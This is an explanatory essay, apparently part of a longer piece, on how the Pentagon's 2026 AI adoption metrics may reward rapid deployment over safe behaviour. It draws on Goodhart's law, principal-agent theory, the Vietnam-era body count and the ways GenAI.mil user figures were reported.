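# How defense adoption metrics for AI could reward rapid deployment over safe behavior

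## What the Pentagon counts when it adopts AI

An adoption metric measures how far or how fast an organization has taken up a new technology. Common ones are the number of people who log in, the number of systems in service, and the days between a product's release and its first use. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) made such metrics central to its work on artificial intelligence. Its leaders now track how quickly AI reaches the force, compare projects by speed, and intend to base funding decisions largely on usage and effect. It is less clear whether these metrics favor AI that behaves safely.

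The Pentagon's AI systems vary widely. Maven, which began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to them. GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, offers commercial chatbots to civilian and military staff. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. A detector that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher can do far more harm than a chatbot that garbles a travel form, yet each adds one to a count of systems deployed.

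A metric is anything people count or time. Most metrics are proxies. A commander wants a targeting tool to improve decisions, but better decisions are hard to count, so the number of log-ins stands in for them. A target is a value of the metric that people must reach and by which their superiors judge them. A proxy can be quite informative, but it becomes much less so once budgets or careers depend on it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. One cause is gaming, which means improving the number without improving what it stands for. The Pentagon has used a poor proxy in weapons buying for decades. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) recounts that officials often treat money spent as the sign of success, partly because a program that spends slowly may lose its funds to another.

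Fielding means giving a system to operational units for real use. A system traditionally goes through two kinds of test first. In a developmental test, engineers check it against its technical specification, mostly under conditions they control. In an operational test, ordinary military users try to do their jobs with it under realistic conditions, which may include bad weather, poor communications and people playing the enemy. An image classifier can score well on its developer's pictures and still be useless to a crew whose camera shakes. Congress thought operational testing important enough to create a separate Pentagon office for it in 1983, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office).

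### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders and commanders a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force, and his plan centered on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader. Three concern warfighting: new tactics with and against AI, software agents for battle management, and simulation. Two concern intelligence, one of which aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The other two are GenAI.mil and a playbook for building office agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Each project had six months to hold a first demonstration with its future users.

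In the memorandum, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the AI office) to establish metrics of deployment velocity and "operational cycle-time" for all seven projects and to make them a focus of its monthly reports. In a speech three days later, he gave the office 30 days to define the velocity metrics and promised that they would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Deployment velocity fairly clearly means how quickly a system moves from availability to use. The memorandum does not define cycle time. Hegseth wrote in the same passage of "learning speed", which suggests the time from a user's complaint to an updated system, but cycle time could equally mean the time a military task takes, such as finding and approving a target. An office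 could update its systems much faster without shortening the task.

A second instruction gave each military department, combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a region or of a certain type) and defense agency 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the first seven. The AI office tracks these projects and ranks them "by speed and impact", again monthly. Hegseth did not say how to weigh speed against impact. Because the projects are ranked against each other, one that fully satisfies its users can still fall down the list if others move faster.

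The only instruction with a numerical performance target requires the AI office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models "deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion in future purchases of models. The 30 days begin when a company releases a model, and the Pentagon does not control that date. Deployment has been slower in at least one case. The Pentagon added an OpenAI product to GenAI.mil in August 2026 after months of security testing, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight advised contractors that awards may come to depend on how often they update, on observed performance, and on their willingness to support any lawful military use. The firm also expected tension with the safety guardrails that are common in commercial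 products.

The instruction on usage and "mission impact" is the one most directly tied to money. Hegseth wrote that decisions about future funding, and about which capabilities to retire, will rest "principally" on these two kinds of figure. A mission impact metric measures how a system changed the military task, rather than how much people used it. The Pentagon has therefore asked for more than a count of speed, and GAO also described the strategy as a call for metrics of mission impact. But usage is easier to measure, because server logs record it, while impact requires a comparison with how the task went before or would have gone without the system.

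The Pentagon's chief budget analyst, the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, will review exercises and experiments that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI" with the aim of adjusting their resources. Hegseth did not order a similar review of exercises in which AI performed badly.

### Who reports to whom

Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, reports to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In January, Hegseth also made Michael the Pentagon's only chief technology officer. Until August 2025, the head of the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary, the second-ranking official, according to GAO. The monthly figures on the projects now go to both Michael and the deputy secretary, who reports to Hegseth. Each quarter, a senior Joint Staff official sends Hegseth a separate report on the services' progress in working AI into their plans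 for fighting.

In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, deputy chief of the AI office (CDAO), described its move down a level as one of the "strong signals to the department" that applied AI had become a priority, though the move might look like a demotion. Michael said in a statement quoted by ExecutiveGov, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." The CDAO's *Organization* page also puts speed first in its account of the office's approach.

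So one office launches the leading projects, defines their metrics, ranks the projects that follow and reports the results. It also houses the Responsible AI Division, whose task, officials told GAO, is to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. The Pentagon's office for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Hegseth gave the test office no part in defining the new metrics, but he gave Michael a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

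### "Imperfect alignment"

In the paragraph where he ordered the speed metrics, Hegseth wrote that the risks of not moving fast enough "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The phrase appears once in the Department of War strategy, without explanation, and can be read in two ways.

Among AI researchers, alignment is the match between what a system does and what its makers or operators want from it. If Hegseth meant this, he was accepting that the military will field some systems before anyone can be confident that they behave as intended. In ordinary Pentagon prose, alignment is agreement among offices, plans and policies, in which case he was accepting only that projects may go ahead before every office has agreed to them. The rest of the memorandum gives the bureaucratic sense some support, since every other use of a form of "align" concerns agreement with policy. But the memorandum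 is about AI models, and somebody on the drafting staff presumably knew the technical meaning of "alignment" in that field.

The difference may matter less than it seems, because the offices whose agreement takes time include those that test and certify, and Hegseth put "test and evaluation and certification" on his list of blockers to eliminate. A project that goes ahead without the testers' agreement may well lack their knowledge of how the system fails. Hegseth did not spell out such a policy, so this is an inference from the text.

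### The case for speed

Advocates of speed point to the Pentagon's slow delivery of new systems, which is hard to defend. A major weapons program now takes more than 12 years to deliver its first usable capability, GAO found, while commercial technology turns over in months. In April 2026 the Space Force gave up on a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and over $7 billion. GAO notes that for every month a program runs late, troops rely on older and less capable equipment. Delay therefore causes casualties too, even if no metric attributes them to it.

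GAO's auditors hold up leading commercial companies as the model, rather than haste as such. These companies build the smallest version that users would find valuable, try prototypes in the conditions where people will use them, reconsider the case for the product at least every six months, and stop early when it fails. The Army's augmented-reality headset program shows what happens otherwise. It produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which fell short of what soldiers needed and are now going into storage. Judged by units produced, the program would have counted as a success. A quick start can even delay delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that this happened to some programs that entered a fast-track route, meant to take five years, with technologies that needed longer to develop.

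Competition with rivals is another reason to adopt AI quickly. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley cited estimates that the Chinese state has put $150–300 billion into the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States. He also pointed to Ukraine, which produces millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000, and adapts them as the fighting changes. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reports that by September the Pentagon's top AI officer was answering calls to slow AI development with the phrase "unilateral disarmament". If an opponent can find and exploit a weakness within days, a force that needs a year to update its software will lose people in the meantime. This argument applies more to swarms and targeting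 tools than to office chatbots, although the same strategy covers them all.

Stanley's strongest evidence came from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He said the Maven Smart System, the command software that grew out of Maven, and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region from weeks to hours. "The question now is not whether it works," he told the subcommittee. These figures measure speed and volume. Stanley gave no rate of mistaken identifications and no comparison with strikes planned the older way, so the figures don't establish whether the work was done better.

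A newer argument for rapid adoption is that the models themselves change quickly. Private AI laboratories raised over $120 billion in 2025, by Stanley's count, and they replace their best models within months. A military that buys on the old schedule will work with tools that its staff have already replaced at home. Hegseth added that new models are becoming "more robust every day". On that view, the 30-day rule is partly a safety measure, because the old model may be more fragile. But military users have also had the least time to discover the new model's faults.

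Perhaps the best reason to field AI quickly is that people learn from using it. Maven's engineers started from the hypothesis that software could sift drone video for analysts. Stanley called the hypothesis "correct but insufficient", because the analysts were switching between eight disconnected screens and better detection alone would not fix that. The engineers learned this by sitting with the users, and no specification would have told them. Early fielding is therefore a kind of test, and it works as one when somebody records the failures and they do little harm, which is true of a bad chatbot draft but not of a wrong target.

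### NSPM-11 and the meaning of safe behavior

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a second document that governs AI at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out a policy with four pillars. Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers and making the most advanced models available "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial or open-source technology where possible and fitting it to its purpose. Assurance requires agencies to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test them to show it. Agencies must also ensure that no company can switch off or materially alter a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and for civil liberties.

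The memorandum contains definitions, which the January strategy lacks:

- Reliability is the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

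The last property is steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives. Together these properties give a workable definition of safe behavior: a system does what its operators intend, within its limits and under their control, even in conditions it wasn't built for. For example, a program that marks military vehicles in drone video might be trained on desert footage shot in daylight. It is reliable if it finds the vehicles at the required rate in the desert by day. It is robust if it still works in snow or smoke, or when an enemy drapes nets over trucks. It is controllable if the crew can notice that it has begun to mark tractors as military vehicles and can correct it or shut it off in time. Knowing whether a unit received the program 12 or 200 days after its release would not show whether the program is reliable, robust or controllable.

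In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads NSPM-11 as demanding both speed and safeguards, with no trade-off between them, but cautions that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, and doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the responsible part.

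Both documents call for speed, and both also call for testing or for measures of impact. Looking at which instructions come with a date, a ranking or money is therefore more useful than comparing their wording.

| Instruction | Document | Date or rhythm | What hangs on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment velocity and cycle time | January strategy | Monthly | Attention of two top officials; benchmark for other programs |
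| Speed and impact of follow-on projects | January strategy | Monthly | Place in a ranking |
| Latest models in service | January strategy | 30 days from public release | Primary criterion in buying models |
| Usage and mission impact | January strategy | None | Principal basis for funding and retirement |
| AI in exercises | January strategy | None | Budget review where AI is missing |
| Faster onboarding of models | NSPM-11 | 120 days, once | Revised procurement process |
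| Standard test methods | NSPM-11 | 120 days, once | White House review |
| Strategy for risk and assurance | NSPM-11 | 120 days, once | White House review |
| Research on reliability, robustness and control | NSPM-11 | None | Priority, if funds are available |

Trump set the same 120-day deadline for standard test methods as for faster onboarding, but the rankings and the funding rule don't treat testing and speed equally. An agency can meet the deadline for test methods by submitting a document. Neither memorandum orders anyone to rank projects by how often they fail, or to move money toward the system that held up best outside its intended conditions. Measuring mission impact could partly fill this gap, since a detector that keeps marking tractors should score badly, but only if someone measures impact well enough to notice.

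On paper, one clause of NSPM-11 gives companies a financial reason to build reliable, controllable systems. The memorandum's policies call for such systems, and Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against those policies. Horowitz saw the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on the military use of its model, as the obvious subtext of the contract provisions. The penalty also applies only to suppliers, so a Pentagon office that quickly fields an unreliable system keeps its place in the monthly ranking.

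## Predicting what a speed target will do

Before a speed ranking starts, its designer can predict roughly where it will draw people's effort. Economists' standard model for this covers jobs that an employer can measure only in part. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) introduced the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' scores in basic skills. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover.

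### A worker with two tasks

The model has an employer and a worker who divides effort between two tasks. Here, task 1 is fielding AI systems and task 2 is checking that they behave safely. Effort has a personal cost to the worker, C, which rises faster the more the worker does. The employer gets a benefit, B, from both tasks but sees a score only for task 1, and that score depends partly on luck. The wage is a fixed sum plus a reward, α₁, for each point of the score. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people like work up to a point, so they will do some without a bonus. Without this assumption, a worker on a fixed wage would do no checking.

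The worker puts effort into fielding until one more unit costs as much as it earns. If both tasks draw on the same hours, a higher reward for fielding makes each hour of checking more expensive, since the worker could have spent it earning the reward. Checking therefore falls, although nobody has told the worker to care less about safety. An employer who foresees this should set the reward at:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

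- B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from one more unit of effort on fielding and on checking.
- C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how steeply the cost of each task rises with effort on that task.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the amount of luck in the score.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of checking the worker drops for each extra unit of fielding, so the numerator is the value of that extra unit minus the value of the checking it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further when the score is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

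Suppose a unit of fielding is worth 3, a unit of checking is worth 4, and each extra unit of fielding displaces half a unit of checking. With a perfectly accurate score, the right reward for each unit of fielding is 3 − 4 × ½ = 1, compared with 3 if fielding were the only task. If checking is worth 8 instead, the right reward is 3 − 8 × ½ = −1, so the employer should in principle penalize fielding.

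The result is strongest when the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Holmström and Milgrom's example is home remodeling, in which delays are frequent and disruptive but contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure the finishing date but not the contractor's attention to detail. For a fixed fee, the contractor will do a fair amount of work and divide it between speed and detail as the homeowner wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus. Commercial building contracts, by contrast, often include bonuses for finishing on time. Holmström and Milgrom attribute this to more standardized work, which lets the buyer specify and monitor quality.

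The model also applies to Hegseth's reason for tying money to metrics, which the Department of War strategy gives as "to enable market dynamics to drive resourcing". Markets offer stronger rewards than bureaucracies. Holmström and Milgrom attribute this to ownership, because an independent business bears the loss when its assets deteriorate and so has a reason to look after them. In American fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically got no incentive pay. A start-up that ships a bad product loses its own customers and capital, but a Pentagon office passes much of the loss to the troops who depend on the product. A strong reward for speed at the Pentagon therefore lacks the restraint it would have in a market.

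An employer who cannot reward careful work can still make rules, and Holmström and Milgrom regard the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement. They derived this for employees doing private business on company time, so applying it to mandatory tests is an inference, but the logic carries over fairly well. A rule that no system enters service untested protects testing even if nobody can score the quality of the tests. Hegseth strengthened the reward for speed and set out to loosen the rules at the same time. In their model, that combination makes sense only where the employer can measure the whole job well.

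### An office with 100 staff-days

Suppose an office has 100 staff-days in a quarter. Integrating a system takes 10 staff-days and testing it takes 15, so the office can field four tested systems or ten untested ones. Each system brings 10 units of benefit, and a serious failure does 100 units of harm. If 2% of tested systems fail, each is worth 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8 units on average, and four yield 32. If 20% of untested systems fail, each is worth 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −10 units on average, and ten produce a net loss of 100.

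Skipping the tests is worthwhile only if ten untested systems yield more than 32 units, or an average of 3.2 each. This requires a failure rate below 6.8%. The table keeps the failure rate of tested systems at 2% and varies the other figures.

| Untested systems that fail | Cost of a failure | Yield of 4 tested | Yield of 10 untested | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 32 | −100 | Test |
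| 6.8% | 100 | 32 | 32 | Equal |
| 5% | 100 | 32 | 50 | Skip tests |
| 20% | 10 | 39.2 | 80 | Skip tests |

A metric that counts deployments ranks ten above four in every row, but ten is the better choice in only two of them. The last row might describe a chatbot that garbles travel forms. Its failures are frequent but do little harm, so the advocates of speed have the better argument. If the failure rate is 2% with testing and 20% without, testing is worthwhile once a failure causes a loss of more than about 31 units. A single rule for chatbots and targeting software is therefore likely to be wrong for one of them.

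All these figures are invented. For a real office, the hardest one to get would be the failure rate of untested systems, because the office can learn it only by testing some of them or waiting for them to fail in use.

### Evidence from factories and elsewhere

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tried the model on 126 workers in five Chinese firms that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. They offered a bonus for quantity, worth about 40% of base pay, and hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and noted who had made it. Productivity rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Workers paid a flat hourly wage accounted for most of the increase in defects. Their defect rate nearly doubled, while workers already on piece rates showed no statistically significant increase. Soldiers and civil servants draw fixed salaries, which makes them more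 like the hourly workers, although a place in a ranking is not a cash bonus.

Other results are mixed, and Hong and colleagues review several in which quality held up. In one of the same factories, an earlier bonus for quantity did no detectable harm on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to meet a deadline. The reports came in faster, and the recommendations, which the editor could trace to their writers, were as good as before. The only decline was in the anonymous comments to authors, which became slightly shorter. Quality seems to suffer mainly where nobody is checking it, as the model predicts.

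Safety work is often of this kind. In the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) thinks that pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive was probably one cause of the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration is easy to measure. Briefly delaying the repair of a backup system seems to carry little risk on any given day, so people under pressure put the repair off.

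A designer can use the model to predict the direction in which a speed target will pull, but not how strongly it will pull in a particular office. That would require knowing how much checking the office drops for each extra system and what the checking was worth, both of which are hard to measure. The basic model also has one worker, one employer and a wage, whereas an AI project has several superiors, a vendor and a budget, and its staff have careers to think of. Holmström and Milgrom list further simplifications, including that people do the same tasks for all time. A designer also can't use the model to determine whether a fast office has skimped on testing, since the office may just be good at its job.

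### What happens to the number

While the multitask model concerns where effort goes, Goodhart's law concerns what then happens to the metric. Goodhart originally wrote, about British monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular wording, about measures that become targets, dates from 1997, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits it to Strathern.

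The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". On this view, the work suffers as well as the information. In one of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by cases handled, which led to hurried, ineffective interviews. When staff were rated by people placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases. An AI office with a deployment quota could likewise field a dozen form-filling assistants before it started on battle management. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, including his final example, the body count in Vietnam.

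*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can diverge from the goal it is meant to track: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The military examples below are hypothetical.

The regressional variant occurs even when nobody does anything wrong. A score is merit plus luck, so picking the highest score also selects for luck. If the AI office ranks forty projects by days to deployment to find the best-run teams, the winner probably has a good team but probably also had some luck, such as a network that already held the right security approval. If merit and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, then when a team scores ten points above average, its merit is, on average, only five points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

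Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure on a metric pushes it outside the range where anyone has observed its link to the goal. Among programs that took one to five years, the quicker ones may well have been better managed. But a 30-day schedule may leave no time for ordinary users to try the system in bad weather, and finishing that quickly may mean only that the office left something out. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls this variant especially frightening because that link can change with little or no warning.

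In causal Goodhart, the person in charge changes the metric directly, which breaks its link to the goal. Analysts log in often to a tool that helps them, so log-ins are a fair sign of usefulness. If a commander orders everyone to log in each morning, the count rises and no longer indicates whether the tool helps.

In the adversarial variant, someone such as a contractor or a program manager has different goals from the person who set the metric. French authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule, a vendor could meet the target by postponing a model's public release until its military version was nearly ready, without delivering it to the military any sooner.

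*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. Both objections are reasonable, but the categories still help a designer because they call for different remedies. Averaging over more deployments reduces the effect of luck, but more data will not stop a vendor from timing its releases.

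Pressure to improve a metric can be merely useless or do real damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how the gaps between the metric and the goal are distributed. Damage is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that the gap is occasionally enormous. Most bad chatbot drafts waste a few minutes of someone's time. Most target recognition errors are also minor, but a rare one can lead to a strike on a bus. A push for more deployments is therefore more dangerous for target recognition, even if the two systems fail equally often.

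### When a speed target does no harm

The same theory implies that a speed target should do little or no harm under some conditions, for example when failures quickly reduce use. If an office's score depends on how many people use its tool, and those people can see when it fails and are free to stop using it, neglecting quality lowers the score. Chatbots come close to meeting these conditions, but a detector that misses vehicles without its users noticing does not, and neither does any tool that commanders order people to use.

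Testing may also speed up later work, in which case C₁₂ in the formula is negative and the right reward for speed is higher. Suppose each untested system in the 100-day office later needs repairs. If the repairs take more than 15 days per system, skipping the test saves no time, and an office that tests will also field more systems. But the incentive to skip tests remains if other staff do the repairs or if the repairs fall in the next quarter.

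Weak rewards should also do little damage, except in extreme cases like the remodeling contract, where any bonus at all changes the outcome. A monthly figure that no one acts on will hardly change how people work. MIT Sloan reported that Holmström advises using low incentives or none when a task is hard to measure. The Pentagon's metrics create stronger incentives than an ignored monthly figure would, because senior officials see the rankings every month and funding depends partly on usage.

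Professional norms may also hold. Test engineers may refuse to sign off on a system they haven't seen work, regardless of the effect on the ranking, and the model allows for people who dislike manipulating a score. It is harder to predict how much pressure such norms can withstand. Holmström recalls that Wells Fargo was known for prudent lending, and that for years its rewards for selling customers additional products were highly profitable. Then the bank tightened its sales goals while measuring branch managers' performance daily, and some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank earned about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties.

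## Choosing what to count

Wartime metrics can be hard to check because the people who report a number are often the only surviving witnesses to the events behind it. A bank that rewards its staff for opening accounts, by contrast, can later ask the customers whether they wanted them. The standard wartime example is the body count, a tally of enemy dead that officers adopted for sensible reasons and that the US military used to judge much of its progress in Vietnam.

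### The body count

Commanders in the Second World War could track their progress on a map, but captured ground was a poor measure in South Vietnam, where troops might clear a valley, leave, and fight for it again a few months later. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there from 1964 to 1968, relied heavily on attrition, which meant killing or capturing Viet Cong guerrillas and North Vietnamese soldiers faster than their side could replace them. Planners called the point at which losses overtook replacements the crossover point. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Washington gave Westmoreland the goal of reaching it by the end of the year.

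An army with that goal needs a way to count enemy dead. Scott Gartner and Marissa Myers, in *Body Counts and "Success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (1995), describe a similar shift in Korea, where the Americans judged success by territory while the front was moving and by enemy casualties once it stopped moving.

Besides counting the dead, commanders needed to know how many fighters the enemy could still recruit, and intelligence agencies disagreed even about how many it already had. The body count also depended on what the enemy chose to do. Thomas Thayer, who analyzed the war's statistics at the Pentagon, argued in *War Without Fronts* (1985) that the communists started most of the fighting and could lower their losses by staying out of reach. A high body count in a given month might therefore mean only that the enemy had decided to attack.

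Soldiers searched the ground after a fight and radioed in a count of the dead. Under the rules, they could include men of fighting age and anyone else who had carried a weapon. Aircrews could add bodies they saw from above. Each company passed its figure to its battalion, and the totals went up through brigade and division to the headquarters in Saigon, which gave them to Washington and to reporters.

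Most of the errors in the body count began with the units in the field. The enemy carried away many of its dead, and searching for the rest could mean walking into mines or an ambush, so a lieutenant might well guess. An infantry platoon and the artillery battery supporting it could both claim the same corpses. Troops could count a dead farmer of fighting age as a guerrilla if nobody looked further. Philip Caputo, who served as a Marine lieutenant, recalled in *A Rumor of War* (1977) that the working rule was to count anyone who was dead and Vietnamese as Viet Cong.

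Officers had a personal stake in the body count. Many commanded a battalion for only about six months, which left little time to earn a good rating, and the count was one of the few figures that superiors could compare across units. Colin Powell, who served on a division staff in Vietnam and later became the country's top military officer, wrote in *My American Journey* (1995) that good commanders produced high counts and won promotion. He asked how an officer could avoid inflating his counts when his rivals were inflating theirs.

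In 1974, Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command posts in Vietnam, and 111 replied. In *The War Managers* (1977), he reported that 61% of them thought units had often inflated the body count, and that only 2% considered it a valid way to measure progress. One general called it "a fake—totally worthless". Another blamed the exaggeration on the intense interest of people like Robert McNamara, the defense secretary until 1968. The generals were answering after the war had gone badly, when they had reason to blame a civilian's statistics, and they were presumably thinking of other people's units. But they had supervised the system and had little to gain by calling their own reports false.

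### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a crowded farming region south of Saigon. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead, about 250 dead of its own, and 748 captured weapons. That is about one weapon for every 15 enemy dead, which would be odd if most of the dead were armed fighters.

The division explained the gap by saying that its helicopters and night patrols killed many people in flooded fields that nobody could search, and that some guerrillas had no weapon or had hidden it. This may account for part of the gap. The journalists Kevin Buckley and Alexander Shimkin, who visited the area and examined hospital records, thought that a large share of the dead were civilians. Their *Newsweek* article, *Pacification's Deadly Price* (1972), put the number of civilian dead as high as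 5,000. The Army's inspector general then concluded, in a secret study, that there was a fairly solid case for between 5,000 and 7,000. Nick Turse, a journalist and historian, published that finding in *A My Lai a Month* (2008).

If all of those civilians were included in the body count, they made up between 46% and 64% of it. The true share may be lower because some civilian deaths probably went unreported, and the inspector general could not establish an exact number. But the division was already recording captured weapons in 1969, so senior officers could easily have calculated the ratio of the body count to weapons captured. They either did not do this or accepted the explanation. Before the operation ended, the Army promoted the division's commander, Major General Julian Ewell, to a larger command.

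In *Sharpening the Combat Edge* (1974), Ewell and Ira Hunt, the division's former chief of staff, explained how they had used statistics to improve its performance. They rated a unit as highly skilled if it killed at least 50 of the enemy for each American it lost, and put the historical US average at about 10. A unit could raise this ratio by fighting better or by shooting people who did not shoot back. The statistics had no category for civilian deaths, so a dead civilian could be counted as an enemy and raise the ratio.

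### How far the count drove conduct

Historians broadly agree that the body count was unreliable but disagree about how much killing it caused. In *Kill Anything That Moves* (2013), Turse argues from Army investigation files and interviews that pressure for high body counts, together with abundant firepower, made the killing of civilians routine. Units posted their tallies, and some gave soldiers extra leave for kills. In his account, atrocities resulted from policy, and the count was one of the main ways policy reached individual soldiers.

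Gary Kulik and Peter Zinoman reject much of this in *Misrepresenting Atrocities* (2014), accusing Turse of generalizing from the worst units and trusting some testimony too readily. Gregory Daddis raises a different objection in *No Sure Victory* (2011). The Army in Vietnam collected figures on everything from village security to roads reopened, and Daddis thinks its deeper problem was that it never worked out which of them showed progress. The importance of the body count also varied from one commander to the next.

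That variation weakens the simplest version of Turse's argument, since the whole Army counted bodies but few divisions had an operation like Speedy Express. The metric may still have contributed, because Ewell pushed harder on the number than most commanders did, and under the multitask model a stronger reward should draw more effort to the rewarded task. The count's separate effect is a matter of judgment, because nobody can rerun the war without it. There is strong evidence that the count corrupted reporting, and fairly strong evidence that it contributed to civilian deaths in some units' operations. The claim that it was the main cause of such deaths across the war rests on much more inference.

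The American count of enemy dead for 1965 to 1974 came to about 950,000. In 1995 the Vietnamese government announced that 1.1 million communist fighters had died between 1954 and 1975. The periods differ, and the American figure surely includes many civilians and omits many soldiers whose comrades buried them. Still, the total may have been closer to the truth than the individual reports that went into it. Even an exact total would not have helped Westmoreland much, because North Vietnam accepted the losses and kept fighting.

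### Who is a GenAI.mil user?

Miscounting chatbot users is far less serious, and the servers log every visit, but someone still has to decide what a user is. Officials and journalists have defined GenAI.mil users in at least three ways: people who have ever opened it, people who used it in a given week, and people who use it every day.

Even the starting point is unclear. Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of 80,000 AI users in December 2025. In Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, his deputy, James Mazol, used the same number for people who were already using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, mostly on models built in-house. Either way, the number describes the use of older tools, but The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported it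 as the number of people on GenAI.mil at its launch.

The platform opened on 9 December. Hegseth emailed the whole workforce to introduce it and wanted everyone to start using it, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Posters in the Pentagon showed him pointing like Uncle Sam. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit told DefenseScoop that the tool had "literally been shoved into our face" without training, and decided not to use it for the time being. The platform still had 1.1 million "unique users" by 2 February, a Pentagon official said in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

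A count of unique users can only rise, because it still includes someone who logged in once in December and never came back. GenAI.mil's count reached 1.2 million "discrete users" in late April, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, and 1.3 million in May. The platform gained more than a million users in its first eight weeks and roughly 200,000 in the next fifteen. A cumulative count slows like this once most willing people have tried a product, and it doesn't measure whether the first million kept using it.

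Michael gave a much more impressive description on 12 June, when he said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that "one-and-a-half-million people out of three-and-a-half million" were using AI every day. DefenseScoop quoted the remark but left out "every day" in its headline, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. Three days later The Next Web reported 1.5 million daily users as a fact. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, described the same 1.5 million simply as personnel using AI, about 43% of the workforce. The percentage in the title is the increase from the 80,000 who had used earlier tools.

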